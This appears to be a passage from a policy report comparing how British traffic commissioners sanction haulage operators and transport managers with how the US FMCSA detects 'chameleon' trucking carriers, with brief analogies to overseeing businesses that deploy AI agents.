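Banning owners from acting as their own transport managers would be harsh on very small companies. If a two-lorry fleet needs only a few hours of management a week, paying an outsider may seem excessive when the owner has the certificate. Unlike an outsider, the owner can also take a lorry off the road and pay for its repair without asking anybody. But when one person holds both roles, there is no second person who might object.

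Rooney tried to put that second person in place through his order against TMA. He disqualified Tucker indefinitely as a transport manager and cut the licence from five vehicles to four. He also revoked the licence, but allowed the company a period of grace until 6 October 2026 to appoint a new manager. Even with a new manager, the company would lose the licence on that date unless Tucker handed his directorship to someone who could show genuine control of the business and reduced his shareholding to 50% or less. Rooney evidently doubted that a manager could stand up to Tucker while Tucker owned and ran the company.

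### Resigning after the inspection

K&A Drive Solutions had one lorry, one trailer, one director and, from the day its licence began in November 2024, a separate transport manager, David Holden. Before granting the licence, the regulator held a public inquiry into the company's possible links with another operator. On paper this was a better arrangement than TMA's, and anyone should have been able to look after a single lorry.

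In March 2026 examiners banned the lorry from the road with an "S"-marked prohibition, used for a significant maintenance failure. DVSA then reviewed the company's maintenance from its documents and found several things unsatisfactory. A week after the prohibition, the company applied to surrender its licence, and Holden later said he had resigned the same day. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for K&A Drive Solutions Ltd OH2073774 and David Holden (Transport Manager)* (2026) records that he wrote to the regulator in May asking it to take his name off the licence. His name stayed there until 16 July, about four months after the date he gave for his resignation.

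The regulator refused to accept the surrender of the licence, so the company could not avoid a hearing. Neither the director nor Holden attended. The deputy commissioner revoked the licence and disqualified the company and its director. He also found that an effective manager would have identified the serious failings, and that Holden seemed to have resigned because of the surrender and the DVSA investigation, not because of any concerns of his own. Holden lost his repute and may not act as a transport manager until he gives a commissioner a fuller account. This probably had little effect on him, because he had already written that he had no current need for his certificate and accepted the consequences of not attending.

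The timing is not unusual. In the case covered by the Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for MOT Commercials Ltd and Jack Elliot*, one manager came off a licence three days before the public inquiry. The regulator learns nothing new from resignations like these.

A resignation can be more useful when the manager gives reasons. In September 2024 the manager of BTW Transport told the regulator that she was leaving because the company had repeatedly ignored her requests for information, and she raised concerns about its finances. The director said the manager had really left because of an examiner's report, according to the Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for BTW Transport LTD (OB2034896) and former transport manager Nichola Ogilvie* (2025). A deputy commissioner revoked the company's licence a year later, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed the company's appeal in *BTW Transport Limited* (2026).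 Commissioners have to decide how much credit a manager deserves for such a resignation. If managers expect to lose their repute whether they speak up or keep quiet, fewer of them will speak up. But if commissioners excused everyone who resigned, absentee managers could avoid sanction by resigning.

A company can sometimes avoid the need for a transport manager by changing its licence. K & B Haulage's manager resigned in August 2024, and two months later the company moved from a standard licence to a restricted one, which does not require a manager. The Traffic Commissioner's *Decision for K & B Haulage Limited and Richard Simcox (OH2040441)* shows that it could still run ten lorries and ten trailers. After a hearing that December, the Traffic Commissioner called the operation dangerous, revoked its licence, and disqualified both the director and the former manager.

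### Is the name worth having?

These cases give a gloomy picture partly because commissioners publish decisions about companies that have got into trouble. When a manager sends a lorry back to the garage and no accident follows, nobody holds a hearing, so the decisions cannot show how often managers do their job.

Even so, the requirement seems worth having. It puts someone in the company who knows the rules, and Gordon did not know them. That person can lose their career over the state of the lorries, even if they own no shares. A regulator can also detect a vacancy much more easily than a weak safety culture. Honest companies have a reason to support the rule too, because a competitor without a manager saves a salary.

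Everyone may start to treat a manager's name as proof that the work is being done. The regulator sees a certificate on file, the director assumes the manager is dealing with maintenance, and the manager assumes the director's records are true. At Birch, the invented marketplace whose AI agent had no refund limit, a named supervisor might have asked for a limit on the first day, but could also have signed a daily review without checking any refunds. An inspector would need to pick some suspicious refunds and ask what the supervisor did about each one, and whether the supervisor had the authority to switch the agent off.

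## How British regulators warn, curtail and revoke

A traffic commissioner who learns that a company has neglected its lorries can issue a formal warning without a hearing. The commissioner must hold a public inquiry, if the company asks for one, before curtailing, suspending or revoking the licence. Losing a licence will put most hauliers out of business, but a warning may leave dangerous lorries on the road.

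### From a faulty trailer to a hearing

William Steadman & Son used four 44-tonne lorries to haul other companies' trailers to and from the Humber ports. William Steadman was its director and transport manager. On 31 July 2024, inspectors banned a trailer from the road with an "S"-marked prohibition. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *William Steadman & Son (Transport) Limited* (2026) describes the case from that prohibition to its end almost two years later.

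A DVSA examiner visited the company in August and rated six of 12 areas unsatisfactory. None of the 13 maintenance records he analysed showed a brake check. Steadman promised a long list of improvements in October, but in January 2025 a second examiner, working from documents, found the company's control of drivers' hours unsatisfactory too.

The commissioner then decided to hold an inquiry. The call-up letter, dated 8 May 2025, listed the prohibitions, the company's failure to inspect vehicles every six weeks as promised, and several undertakings it seemed to have broken. It also asked for proof of funds and advised the company, partly in capitals, to plan for losing its licence. Steadman received a separate letter about his position as manager. Commissioners are not allowed to consider written evidence they have not disclosed, so a company should know the case against it before the inquiry.

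Some cases start with a letter proposing to revoke the licence. The company can then ask for an inquiry, but if it doesn't reply, it can lose the licence without one.

A single commissioner hears the case, normally in public. The Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Statutory document 10* explains that the company can call its own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's, and that the commissioner can hear the case even if nobody from the company turns up. The commissioner only has to find that a failing is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal court.

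Steadman came with a solicitor on 12 June. Deputy commissioner Moxon asked when he had last looked at DVSA's guide to keeping vehicles roadworthy, and he admitted that he had only scanned it. He had not realised that he had to review the inspection sheet before a lorry went back to work. Number-plate cameras had recorded lorries on the road before the inspector signed them off. In his favour, an examiner had reported an overall improvement two weeks earlier, nobody accused him of dishonesty, and it was his first inquiry.

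Commissioners also need to know how each sanction would affect the business. Steadman said that an external manager might cost £2,000 a month, and that many such managers did not want clients with a red or amber risk score. If he was right, the score that examiners use to find weak companies also makes it harder for those companies to hire a manager who could improve them.

### Two questions from case law

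A commissioner must revoke a standard licence if the holder has lost its good repute, lacks the required money or has no suitable transport manager, unless the commissioner allows a period of grace to fix a problem such as a missing manager. The commissioner may choose whether to revoke, suspend or curtail a licence for other failings, such as broken undertakings, false statements and prohibitions in the past five years.

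A finding of lost repute ends a standard licence, so commissioners have to consider whether that would be proportionate before they make the finding. They ask two questions, each named after an earlier appeal. The *Priority Freight* question (2009) is how likely the operator is to comply in future. The *Bryan Haulage* question (2002) is whether the operator ought to go out of business because of its conduct.

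Commissioners first ask the *Priority Freight* question, which is how likely the operator is to comply in future. The Upper Tribunal's *Hard Concrete Limited & Anor* (2025) explains that if compliance is very likely, the operator may not be one that ought to close. The answer depends on whether the commissioner can trust the operator, judged by weighing the good features of its record against the bad. The Senior Traffic Commissioner's guidance justifies relying on trust on the practical ground that nobody could afford to police every operator all day.

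Commissioners need to ask both questions. If they looked only at past conduct, they might close a company that had already put things right, even though the guidance says regulatory action should not be a punishment in itself. Looking only at future compliance could lead them to close a company over trivial failings that it was likely to repeat.

The questions came from cases about standard licences, but the tribunal has also approved their use for restricted ones. It reasoned that any licence is a possession under human rights law, so revoking it must be proportionate. But a builders' merchant may survive without its own lorries, so the commissioner can ask whether it deserves to lose the licence whatever the consequences.

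Moxon answered both questions against Steadman. Evidence from April 2025 showed that 30% of the company's safety inspections had not included a brake test, and an inspection that month had recorded incorrect brake readings. This was eight months after DVSA had raised the subject. Steadman had not consistently kept his promises to DVSA, which made Moxon less willing to believe new ones. She accepted that the company would probably stop trading, but decided its conduct justified that. She revoked the licence and barred Steadman for a year from holding a licence or acting as a transport manager.

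### The range of sanctions

The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain recorded these outcomes from inquiries into lorry operators suspected of breaking the rules:

| Action | Effect | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal warning | The licence is unchanged, but the warning counts at any later inquiry | 214 | 176 |
| Curtailment or conditions | Fewer vehicles, or new restrictions | 259 | 221 |
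| Suspension | A temporary halt | 79 | 66 |
| Revocation | The licence ends | 261 | 181 |
| Disqualification of licence holder | No new licence, for a set period or indefinitely | 70 | 52 |
| Disqualification of transport manager | No managing of any licensed fleet | 108 | 81 |
| No action | None | 46 | 33 |
| **Inquiries completed** | | **842** | **682** |

One inquiry can lead to several of these actions, so the rows do not add up to the total. The 682 inquiries in 2024-25 led to 181 revocations, or about 27 for every 100 inquiries. Curtailments and conditions were more common, at 32 for every 100.

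Few operators face an inquiry in any one year. With 66,222 goods licences in issue, there was about one compliance inquiry for every 97 licences and one revocation for every 366. These figures exclude licences that commissioners revoked without a hearing. The rates may be low because most operators comply, or because commissioners never hear about many of those that don't. Inquiries fell by 19% in a year, while the number of licences fell by less than 1%. Safer fleets could explain that, but so could the drop in referrals from enforcement officers that worried the commissioner overseeing Scotland.

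Outcomes also differ between regions. In the West of England, 46 of 124 inquiries (37%) led to revocation, compared with six of 39 in Scotland (15%). Eleven of the Scottish inquiries ended without any action, compared with 22 of the 643 elsewhere. The cases may have been different, and the Scottish numbers are small. The Senior Traffic Commissioner accepts some variation, and warns commissioners in guidance not to pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of a case.

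The guidance gives starting points for different kinds of conduct to keep decisions roughly consistent. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Decision for Sukhvinder Singh (OD0260670)* (2026) sets out the top two. "Severe" covers deliberate or reckless acts that compromised road safety. "Severe to serious" covers persistent failures with an inadequate response or an earlier public inquiry. The options in a "severe to serious" case range from a significant temporary curtailment, through a suspension of up to 28 days, to revocation with disqualification.

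A commissioner can combine a lesser sanction with new promises from the company. The East of England company that had failed for years to list its vehicles had also let them run without a driver's card in the tachograph. The commissioner curtailed its licence for a period, and did not revoke it only because the company accepted onerous undertakings. In the West of England, a commissioner suspended a licence for nearly three months after finding that a director had repeatedly broken the rules on drivers' hours over seven years.

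### Three inquiries in four years

Long before its two bad audits, M&M Catering Supplies had a history of overloading. In September 2022 a commissioner gave it a formal warning and accepted its promise to add a 7.5-tonne lorry to its licence before October. M&M did not add the lorry, and the regulator wrote proposing to revoke the licence. M&M then failed to pay its continuation fee, so the licence lapsed before the regulator revoked it. The company applied for another licence in December and had one by February 2023.

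In August 2024 DVSA stopped one of the company's vehicles and found defective tyres, which led to a second inquiry. The commissioner, Kevin Rooney, learned that the company had a 100% failure rate at the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test, and had presented some of its vans in a dangerous condition. He let the company keep its licence in return for new undertakings, but warned that its compliance would have to be close to perfect if it came to his attention again.

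The third inquiry was on 1 July 2026. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Decision for M&M Catering Supplies Ltd (OH2061924)* (2026) records that the director, Mr Sert, blamed a missed safety inspection on his garage closing for Christmas. Deputy commissioner Rakesh Sharma pointed out that Christmas comes at the same time every year. Sert had also promised to have his vans inspected every eight weeks, but had not done so. He said the garage had told him it was unnecessary, and that it would be expensive. The company could show an average bank balance of only £4,270, but needed £8,200 for four vehicles.

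Sharma considered cutting the licence to one vehicle, which the company had enough money to support. But the company was already running only one lorry, and the failings had arisen with that lorry. He revoked the licence from 1 August and disqualified Sert for 12 months.

By Sharma's reasoning, curtailment can help a company that has taken on more lorries than it can manage, but not one that cannot look after a single lorry. Curtailment might work better for some AI agents. One lorry with bad brakes can kill several people, but if a regulator limited refunds at Birch to £50, each loss would be small even if nobody at Birch was paying attention.

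Sharma was not convinced that revoking M&M's licence would close the business, because Sert had previously managed with vans alone. Vans of up to 3.5 tonnes generally need no operator's licence for work within Great Britain, so the regulator was losing its authority over the vehicles that Sert had failed to inspect.

M&M seems to have had too many chances. Hard Concrete, a small firm west of London, received three formal warnings between 2019 and 2023. The commissioner issued the last one after DVSA had found five areas of the firm's maintenance unsatisfactory, and at the same time allowed it to expand its fleet. That decision is hard to defend, even though the company had to promise an independent audit in return.

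A company that improves after a warning has no reason to appear at another inquiry, so published decisions do not record the improvement. The annual statistics count warnings but do not show how many of the warned companies improved. Commissioners could test whether second chances work by publishing the share of warned companies that return to an inquiry within, say, three years.

### Revocation with a way back

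Sukhvinder Singh, a sole trader in the West Midlands, had held a licence since 1995 and ran one lorry, a 38-year-old Mercedes. He went to India during the winter of 2024-25 and left a driver in charge of the transport. Cameras recorded the lorry 257 times between mid-December and late March. It went 208 days between safety inspections, when the maximum should have been 84, and it failed six MOTs in a row.

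At the inquiry in February 2026, commissioner Miles Dorrington found Singh evasive and poorly informed about his duties. He also noted that Singh looked relaxed and did not fidget, but this proves little either way, and the cameras and test results were much better evidence.

Singh's conduct met the definitions of both "severe" and "severe to serious". Dorrington gave Singh some credit for taking responsibility and promising to get training, and placed him at the very top of the lower category, "severe to serious". He answered the *Priority Freight* question with a firm no, ruled out suspension and curtailment, and revoked the licence.

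But he did not disqualify Singh. He said he would probably look favourably on a new application for one vehicle if Singh completed a training course and had all of DVSA's guide read to him. Singh would also have to promise an independent audit within six months of getting the licence and, if he kept the old Mercedes, have it inspected every six weeks.

Dorrington told Singh that he could not be trusted, but also explained how he could get his licence back. Dorrington was judging Singh as he appeared at the hearing, and training could change that. M&M kept its licence by making promises about the future, whereas Singh had to do the training before he could have a new one. This seems a better approach than accepting another undertaking.

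Dorrington weakened the revocation's effect by delaying it until 5 April, two months after the hearing, so that Singh could wind up his transport work or apply again. Applications for goods licences took a little over six weeks on average in 2024-25, so Singh might have had a new licence by then and not had to stop at all.

Commissioners across the country recorded 181 revocations in 2024-25 but only 52 disqualifications of licence holders. By that measure, Dorrington's decision not to disqualify Singh looks fairly ordinary, though he called it exceptional.

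### What an appeal can change

A company that loses its licence can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, where a judge sits with two specialist members. It can also ask for a stay, which postpones the commissioner's order until the tribunal has decided the appeal. The company must first ask the commissioner for the stay, and can ask the tribunal if the commissioner refuses.

The tribunal reviews the decision instead of holding the inquiry again. In Steadman's case it asked whether Moxon's decision was "plainly wrong", or whether she had made an error of law or treated him unfairly. The company had to show that the reasoning and the law required a different view. The tribunal also cannot consider anything that happened after the decision, so a company cannot help its appeal by fixing its brake tests while it waits.

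Steadman's solicitor argued that Moxon had concentrated on old failings and overlooked the examiner's favourable report. The Upper Tribunal disagreed, because Moxon had summarised the report in detail and had good reason to regard the brake problems as current. The solicitor also complained that the company had not had a period of grace to find another manager, but nobody had asked for one. The tribunal acknowledged that asking is a tactical risk, since it implies that the company no longer meets the requirements. The solicitor could still have requested 14 days to apply if Moxon found against his client. The tribunal dismissed the appeal in May 2026.

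Hard Concrete did better, although its record was arguably worse. By early 2024 an assessment had rated 11 areas of its operation unsatisfactory. Its sole director, Jatinder Singh Dhillon, was also one of its drivers, so he had to conduct his own disciplinary discussion when he exceeded the limit on driving without a break. Shortly before the inquiry, a garage found two illegal tyres on a lorry five days after a driver's check had recorded no defects.

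Within a week of the call-up letter, Dhillon, whose first language is not English, had asked for a later hearing date because he wanted legal advice and needed time to afford it. The deputy commissioner, John Baker, refused the next day, saying that representation was optional and many operators came without it. After the inquiry in June 2024, Baker revoked the company's two licences and disqualified Dhillon for six months.

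The Upper Tribunal allowed the appeal because Baker had not properly considered whether Dhillon could present the case on his own. A lawyer might have explained the company's improvements more clearly and argued for a lesser sanction. The tribunal sent the case back for a new hearing. It did not think the revocation was plainly wrong on the evidence Baker had, and it warned Dhillon that the result might be the same.

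The appeal shows why a regulator should be careful about saving time in ways that disadvantage a company. Baker wanted to minimise delay, but almost eight months after his decision the case had to start again. The tribunal had granted a stay in August 2024, so the company could keep running its lorries in the meantime.

### Waiting for the hearing

The commissioners aim to list 95% of inquiries for a date within 12 weeks of deciding to hold them. They met that deadline for 82% in 2024-25, down from 85% at the start of the previous year. The target covers only the last part of the wait. Steadman's inquiry took place five weeks after his call-up letter and 316 days after the prohibition that started the case.

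Examiners can ban a dangerous lorry immediately, which makes the wait less alarming. But they ban only the vehicles they find, and a commissioner cannot suspend the whole licence in the meantime if the company insists on a hearing. Delay could do much more damage with AI agents. Birch's customers were taking £12,000 a day in false refunds, which would come to almost £3.8 million over 316 days. A regulator of AI agents would need the power to stop an agent first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

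Part of the delay is outside the commissioners' control. The Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain attribute the missed target largely to two offices that were moving or being refurbished. DVSA supplies the commissioners' buildings and staff. When it reorganised the support service, Wales lost the bilingual staff who had worked for its commissioner, and for a time people in northern England managed the Welsh cases. Five of the nine hearing centres do not meet the agreed specification, mostly because of poor accessibility. The commissioners were still waiting to see an independent audit, due in 2024, of the reorganisation.

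These mundane problems affect how well the licence works. Although a commissioner has the power to close a haulage company, they cannot hire a clerk to arrange the hearing. The commissioners think continued lack of progress would strengthen the case for separating the tribunal from the licensing service.

### Still on the road

Scorpion Engineering, a Swindon company with seven authorised vehicles, received twelve prohibitions and five fixed penalties in five years. It makes fleet deliveries for leasing firms and runs a 24-hour recovery service and a workshop (Tindall, 2026, *‘Shockingly high’ prohibitions at fleet delivery firm*). It had already been through a public inquiry in 2017.

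Rooney held another on 9 October 2025. According to the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Pushed past the limits* (2026), he found that the director, Nigel Hannon, had knowingly run vehicles beyond their design limits, even after enforcement officers had pointed out the problem. Rooney decided "emphatically" that he could not trust the company to comply in future. Hannon and the company lost their good repute, so Rooney had to revoke its licence.

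But the revocation was not due to take effect until 24 January 2026, 15 weeks after the inquiry. By 13 January the company had appealed and applied for a stay, which could postpone the revocation further.

Commissioners have reasons for allowing some time, since customers need to find another haulier, drivers need to find other jobs, and lorries may be halfway through a contract. In the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Decision for Tariq Ali and Partners is a partnership t/a Calder Stores* (2025), the deputy commissioner delayed the revocation to allow for "notification and any essential winding-down". But the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Decision for Nored Transport Ltd OF1137478 and Transport Manager Edgar Prokofjevs* (2026) ended a licence at 11.45 on the night of the inquiry. Fifteen weeks seems much too long for an operator whose director knowingly took risks.

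Stays can add far more time. Moxon gave Steadman only eight days from her decision of 10 July 2025, and the commissioner refused a stay. The tribunal granted one, and the company was still operating when it lost the appeal ten months later. The tribunal then allowed another 28 days for an orderly closure. A stay protects a company that goes on to win its appeal, since winning is of little use to a haulier that has already sold its lorries. But if the commissioner was right, other road users bear the risk while the company keeps operating.

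Some operators keep running vehicles after they lose their licence. BTW Transport first lost its licence on 6 November 2024. Its director contested the decision, but according to the Traffic Commissioners for Great Britain's *Penalties for continued failure*, he deliberately let the vehicles run for three more weeks, knowing he had no authority to use them. In his decision, Dorrington told Singh that DVSA would impound his lorry if he did the same.

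## American trucking firms that return under new names

The regulator already knew BTW Transport when the company ran vehicles without a licence. An American owner whose trucking company has lost its right to operate can register a new company and keep using the same trucks, which is harder to spot. Officials call such companies chameleon carriers.

In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Two months earlier, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking and bus companies that cross state lines, had ordered the operator to stop running, but the company had come back under a new identity. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that at the time an owner could apply online with the same name, address and phone number as the closed company. FMCSA had no process for detecting such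 matches.

### Getting a number

Every company that runs trucks across state lines needs a USDOT number, which FMCSA uses to track the company's inspections, audits and crashes. In 2012 a company got one by submitting its name, officers, address, phone numbers and tax number. A retailer carrying its own stock could start work as soon as it had the number. Most companies carrying other people's goods also had to pay $300 to apply for operating authority, a federal permission that sets out what kind of work they may do.

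If Rowan Haulage were American, it would need liability insurance, but it would not have to name a qualified transport manager, show that it had about $60,000 for repairs, or get approval for its yard. The legal test for operating authority was similar to the British one: FMCSA could refuse a company that was unfit, or unwilling or unable to follow the rules. But after the Sherman crash, bus companies and household movers were the only groups whose applications it investigated in every case, and they made up 2% of new applicants in 2010. FMCSA had no power to refuse companies that carried only their own goods.

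The volume of applications explains much of this. About 66,000 new carriers applied in 2010, about 14 times as many as the new goods applications that Britain's commissioners decided in 2024-25. GAO found that six FMCSA specialists could vet about 175 companies a month. At that rate, vetting every new applicant would have taken almost 190 specialists, and the agency had a little over 1,000 staff. That would have been a heavy burden, but not an absurd one for an industry whose crashes killed more than 3,600 people in 2009.

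### After the trucks start running

FMCSA examined most new companies only after they had started work. In 2012 a new company had to undergo a safety audit within 18 months. The auditor looked at drivers' qualifications and hours, maintenance, accident records, and drug and alcohol testing, mainly to teach the company the rules. A company that failed could keep operating while it prepared a corrective plan, but it lost its registration if it didn't produce an acceptable one within 45 to 60 days.

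From 2009 the audit included six yes-or-no questions about links with other carriers, but auditors had little guidance on what to do with the answers. Florida officers pointed out that the managers of two companies can know each other for legitimate reasons. Even an auditor who was sure that a company was a chameleon could not take it off the road for that reason alone. FMCSA issued guidance in August 2012 and trained more than 850 people that autumn.

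Safety ratings were rarer than audits. A carrier normally gets a rating only after a compliance review, an in-depth examination mostly reserved for companies with a high crash risk. Officials carried out about 15,000 of these reviews in the 2010 financial year, or roughly three for every 100 active carriers. More than four times as many companies applied to enter the industry that year, so most carriers had probably never received a rating. A company that had returned under a new name therefore did not stand out for lacking one.

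### How the switch works

Cottonwood Freight, an invented Florida company, has six trucks and one owner. Inspectors find bad brakes and falsified driving records. FMCSA fines the company and, when it doesn't pay, orders it to stop operating.

The owner closes Cottonwood and leaves the fine unpaid. His wife sets up Mesquite Hauling, which has its own tax number, and applies for a USDOT number. The owner repaints the doors of the six trucks, and the same drivers take them out for the same customers. When an inspector looks up the new USDOT number, the record shows no bad brakes or unpaid fines.

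He could also have set up Mesquite before Cottonwood got into trouble, so that he had a spare USDOT number ready and would not have to stop work for even a day. Holding several numbers is legal because some companies have good reasons to keep parts of their business separate.

Owners do not always take care to hide the link to their old company. GAO (2009) identified 20 bus companies that had probably reopened under new names after closing. One, in California, operated from a shop with the old company's brochures and business cards still on the counter. Roadside inspectors have caught other companies by noticing an old name under fresh paint. In Florida, an inspector became suspicious of a truck whose company name was written in marker pen on a piece of cardboard.

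### Matching new companies to old ones

GAO tried to find chameleons without relying on luck. It compared companies that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier registered since 1974, and scored each pair with this formula:

score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × Social Security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number + phone + 0.5 × address

Each item counts as 1 if the two companies match and 0 if they don't. A Dun & Bradstreet number, which identifies a business location, earns two points, like the tax numbers, because two unrelated companies should not share one. An address earns only half a point because more than 10 million pairs had one in common. The formula multiplies the value for the company's name by the value for the officer's name, so neither counts unless both match. Two companies called Eagle Trucking may be unrelated, but they are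 probably connected if each is run by a Robert Kowalczyk.

GAO set the threshold at 1.5. It also required a motive for the older company to disappear: a bankruptcy, a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating, or a finding that the company was unsafe. The motive had to predate the new company's registration.

The method flagged 759 new applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. The total number of applicants also grew, so the flagged share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. About 94% of the companies flagged over the six years were freight carriers, which FMCSA's vetting did not cover.

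| New applicants, 2005-2010 | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Later had a severe crash | 996 (18%) | 18,838 (6%) |
| Later fined | 349 (6%) | 7,257 (2%) |
| Later ordered to stop operating | 415 (7%) | 33,760 (11%) |

Flagged companies were three times as likely to have a crash that killed or injured someone. Their crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

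These figures justify checking flagged companies first, but they probably exaggerate how dangerous a chameleon's trucks are. GAO counted companies rather than miles driven, and a company with 20 trucks has more chances to crash than a company with one. GAO also included companies that never operated. Thousands of applicants leave the industry soon after applying, whereas someone who already has trucks, drivers and customers is likely to start work at once. A fairer test would compare flagged and unflagged companies of similar size that drove similar distances.

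The last row of the table shows that FMCSA ordered fewer of the flagged companies off the road, which is odd if they were so much worse. Perhaps their owners had learned how to avoid such orders, or many of the orders went to beginners who made basic mistakes.

### Wrong matches and missed ones

A new company can resemble an old one for innocent reasons. The owners may have divorced, one of them may have died, or the business may have moved to another state. GAO therefore checked whether companies with a motive to disappear matched new applicants more often than companies without one. Among applicants in 2009, the rates were:

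- with a motive: 1,198 ÷ 207,146, or about 58 in 10,000;
- without a motive: 2,064 ÷ 910,160, or about 23 in 10,000.

If every match were innocent, the two rates should have been about the same. Companies with a motive matched about two and a half times as often as those without one, so the method was finding some real cases. But the same figures suggest many false alarms. If companies without a motive matched only for innocent reasons, and companies with a motive had innocent matches at the same rate, then 23 of every 58 matches in the suspicious group, or about 40%, would be innocent. This estimate is rough because some companies with clean records may also have been hiding something. Still, it is a strong reason to treat a flag as the start of an investigation, as GAO recommended.

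The formula would also miss Mesquite Hauling. If the company kept Cottonwood's yard but got a new phone number, it would score 0.5. It would still score 0.5 if the husband registered it in his own name, because the company's name had changed. GAO considered comparing trucks' identification numbers and licence plates but left them out. That comparison would match anyone who bought a used truck to its previous owner, but it could also catch chameleons, which can often afford to replace everything except their trucks.

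FMCSA also noted that some owners change their company's name before officials have recorded any violations, so the old company's record shows no motive for the change. The most experienced chameleon carriers may therefore be the least likely to be caught.

A company that deploys AI agents could reopen under a new name even more easily than a trucking firm, since it has no trucks for an inspector to recognise. A regulator might compare the new company's payment details, its accounts with the model's developer and the instructions it gives its agents with those of the old company, but only if the regulator had already collected the old company's information.

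### Why it matters when the regulator looks

Applicants have to satisfy FMCSA before it grants them operating authority, but once it has granted authority, the agency has to prove that a company is a chameleon. In 2012 it was unclear whether FMCSA should use a federal legal test or the law of the state concerned, so its lawyers gathered evidence for both. Officials in the southern region said that cases that used to take three to six weeks were taking six to 12 months.

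State laws could make it hard for FMCSA to hold a new company responsible for an old one. Florida required proof that the same people were involved in both companies, so a case was difficult if the owner had put the new one in his wife's name. In New York, FMCSA could struggle if the two companies had ever operated at the same time. Texas did not hold a new company responsible for the old one's liabilities unless it had clearly accepted them. FMCSA officials suspected that some owners chose where to incorporate with these differences in mind.

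The fine for a first offence of evading the rules was $200 to $500, which could be less than the application fee. Higher fines could help, but they also give an owner more reason to abandon the company that owes them. FMCSA was already seeking higher fines and a single federal test when GAO published its report.

Checking applicants before approving them seemed to work better. Between August 2008 and May 2011, FMCSA vetted 5,777 bus companies and household movers and rejected 1,408 of them, or 24%. Some had failed to answer its questions, so not all of them were necessarily chameleons. Another 527 movers changed their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials believed that some did so to avoid scrutiny. Licensing only some kinds of AI agent could create a similar loophole.

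### From the 2012 study to Motus

FMCSA accepted GAO's advice and began testing the same matching formula in June 2013. In February 2016, it extended its vetting to all new applicants, including freight companies. GAO marked its recommendations as implemented, which means that FMCSA had built the checks but doesn't show that fewer chameleon carriers were on the road.

*FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System*, a column in the trade publication FreightWaves, is much less complimentary. It reports that FMCSA spent $3.5 million between 2012 and 2016 on a detection system called ARCHI, which screened 90,000 applicants and flagged 8,000. The column calls the money wasted but concedes that nobody knows whether the system worked. A leaked government memo from November 2025 proposed building much the same system without mentioning ARCHI. Meanwhile, the private company DAT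 had built a free tool for checking whether an address or phone number once belonged to a closed carrier.

Carriers were also registering at a faster rate. They received about 55,000 new USDOT numbers in the first half of 2025, and 141 registrations listed the main contact as "NO NAME GIVEN".

On 19 May 2026 FMCSA opened a new registration system, Motus, to trucking companies. Applicants must now scan a government identity document and their face, and an outside service checks that the business is genuine, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). The department says that under the old system a fraudster needed only an email address, a name and a physical address. Cannon (2026) reported in *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* that about 800,000 existing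 registrants must also prove their identity when they first use Motus.

The U.S. Department of Transportation may have overstated how new its identity check was. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, it said that an earlier tool, URSA, already had one and was flagging about 950 applications a month. Motus would add checks on the business for riskier transactions, such as a change of legal name or tax number.

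Identity checks should make it harder to register under an invented or stolen name. They also let FMCSA reliably see that one person has opened five companies, if someone checks for this. But Mesquite's owner would pass because she is who she says she is.

### The first six months

About a week after the launch, FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, said the agency had "officially locked the door on bad actors". According to Dills (2026) in *'Milestone transition'*, Barrs's evidence was that 120,000 people had applied to use Motus, FMCSA had processed 10,000 applications, and more than 13,000 carriers had claimed their existing numbers. These figures don't show how many chameleon carriers Motus had stopped. More useful figures would be how many applicants were rejected because of links to closed companies, and how many of those rejections were upheld when challenged.

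The early problems are better documented. Overdrive's *FMCSA suspends USDOT deactivations as Motus issues mount for carriers* describes an applicant who tried about five devices, asked for a supervisor at least six times and waited nearly a month for his authority. Motus mistakenly suspended Jeffrey Crise, who owns two trucks, for a month. Dills (2026) reports in *FMCSA cleaning up Motus mess one carrier at a time* that the system also showed Crise's old freight broker authority as active, although he had long since stopped using it and had no bond on file. FMCSA did not tell him when it had corrected the errors.

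A month without work could ruin a two-truck business, so these mistakes are serious even if they are rare. They also weakened enforcement, although Motus was meant to clean up the register. Carriers must update their details every two years or lose their numbers, but FMCSA's *Temporary Suspension of USDOT Inactivation in Motus* paused deactivation for carriers that had missed the deadline since 1 June. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) shows that the pause was still in force in mid-September, with no end date.

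Prosecutors are a possible backstop. The transportation department's watchdog referred 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in six months, according to a November report (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*). The cases covered falsified inspections and fraudulent registrations as well as reincarnated companies. Even if all 20 had involved reincarnated companies, they would be very few compared with the several thousand suspicious registrations that the department estimates exist.

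### What Congress might add

The day after Motus opened, a congressman from Ohio proposed in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Taylor of Ohio* (Taylor, 2026) that FMCSA build a tool to look for signs that two companies are really one. It would compare their owners, managers, addresses, trucks, drivers, insurance policies and premises, and consider whether the new company was created to escape an order or a bad record. The tool would cover far more than GAO's formula did, and might help FMCSA spot Mesquite through its trucks and drivers.

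The amendment's broad definition of a chameleon carrier would cover companies that change identity to avoid a penalty, escape a bad safety record or get cheaper insurance. Including insurance makes sense because higher premiums, like penalties, give dangerous companies a reason to become safer.

An FMCSA employee, not the software, would make the final decision. A rejected applicant would learn which factors the tool had flagged, get 30 days to correct the application, and receive a new decision within another 30 days. Somebody like Crise would badly need that information, but a chameleon could also use it to work out what to change before trying again. FMCSA could reduce that risk by keeping the first application and comparing it with the second.

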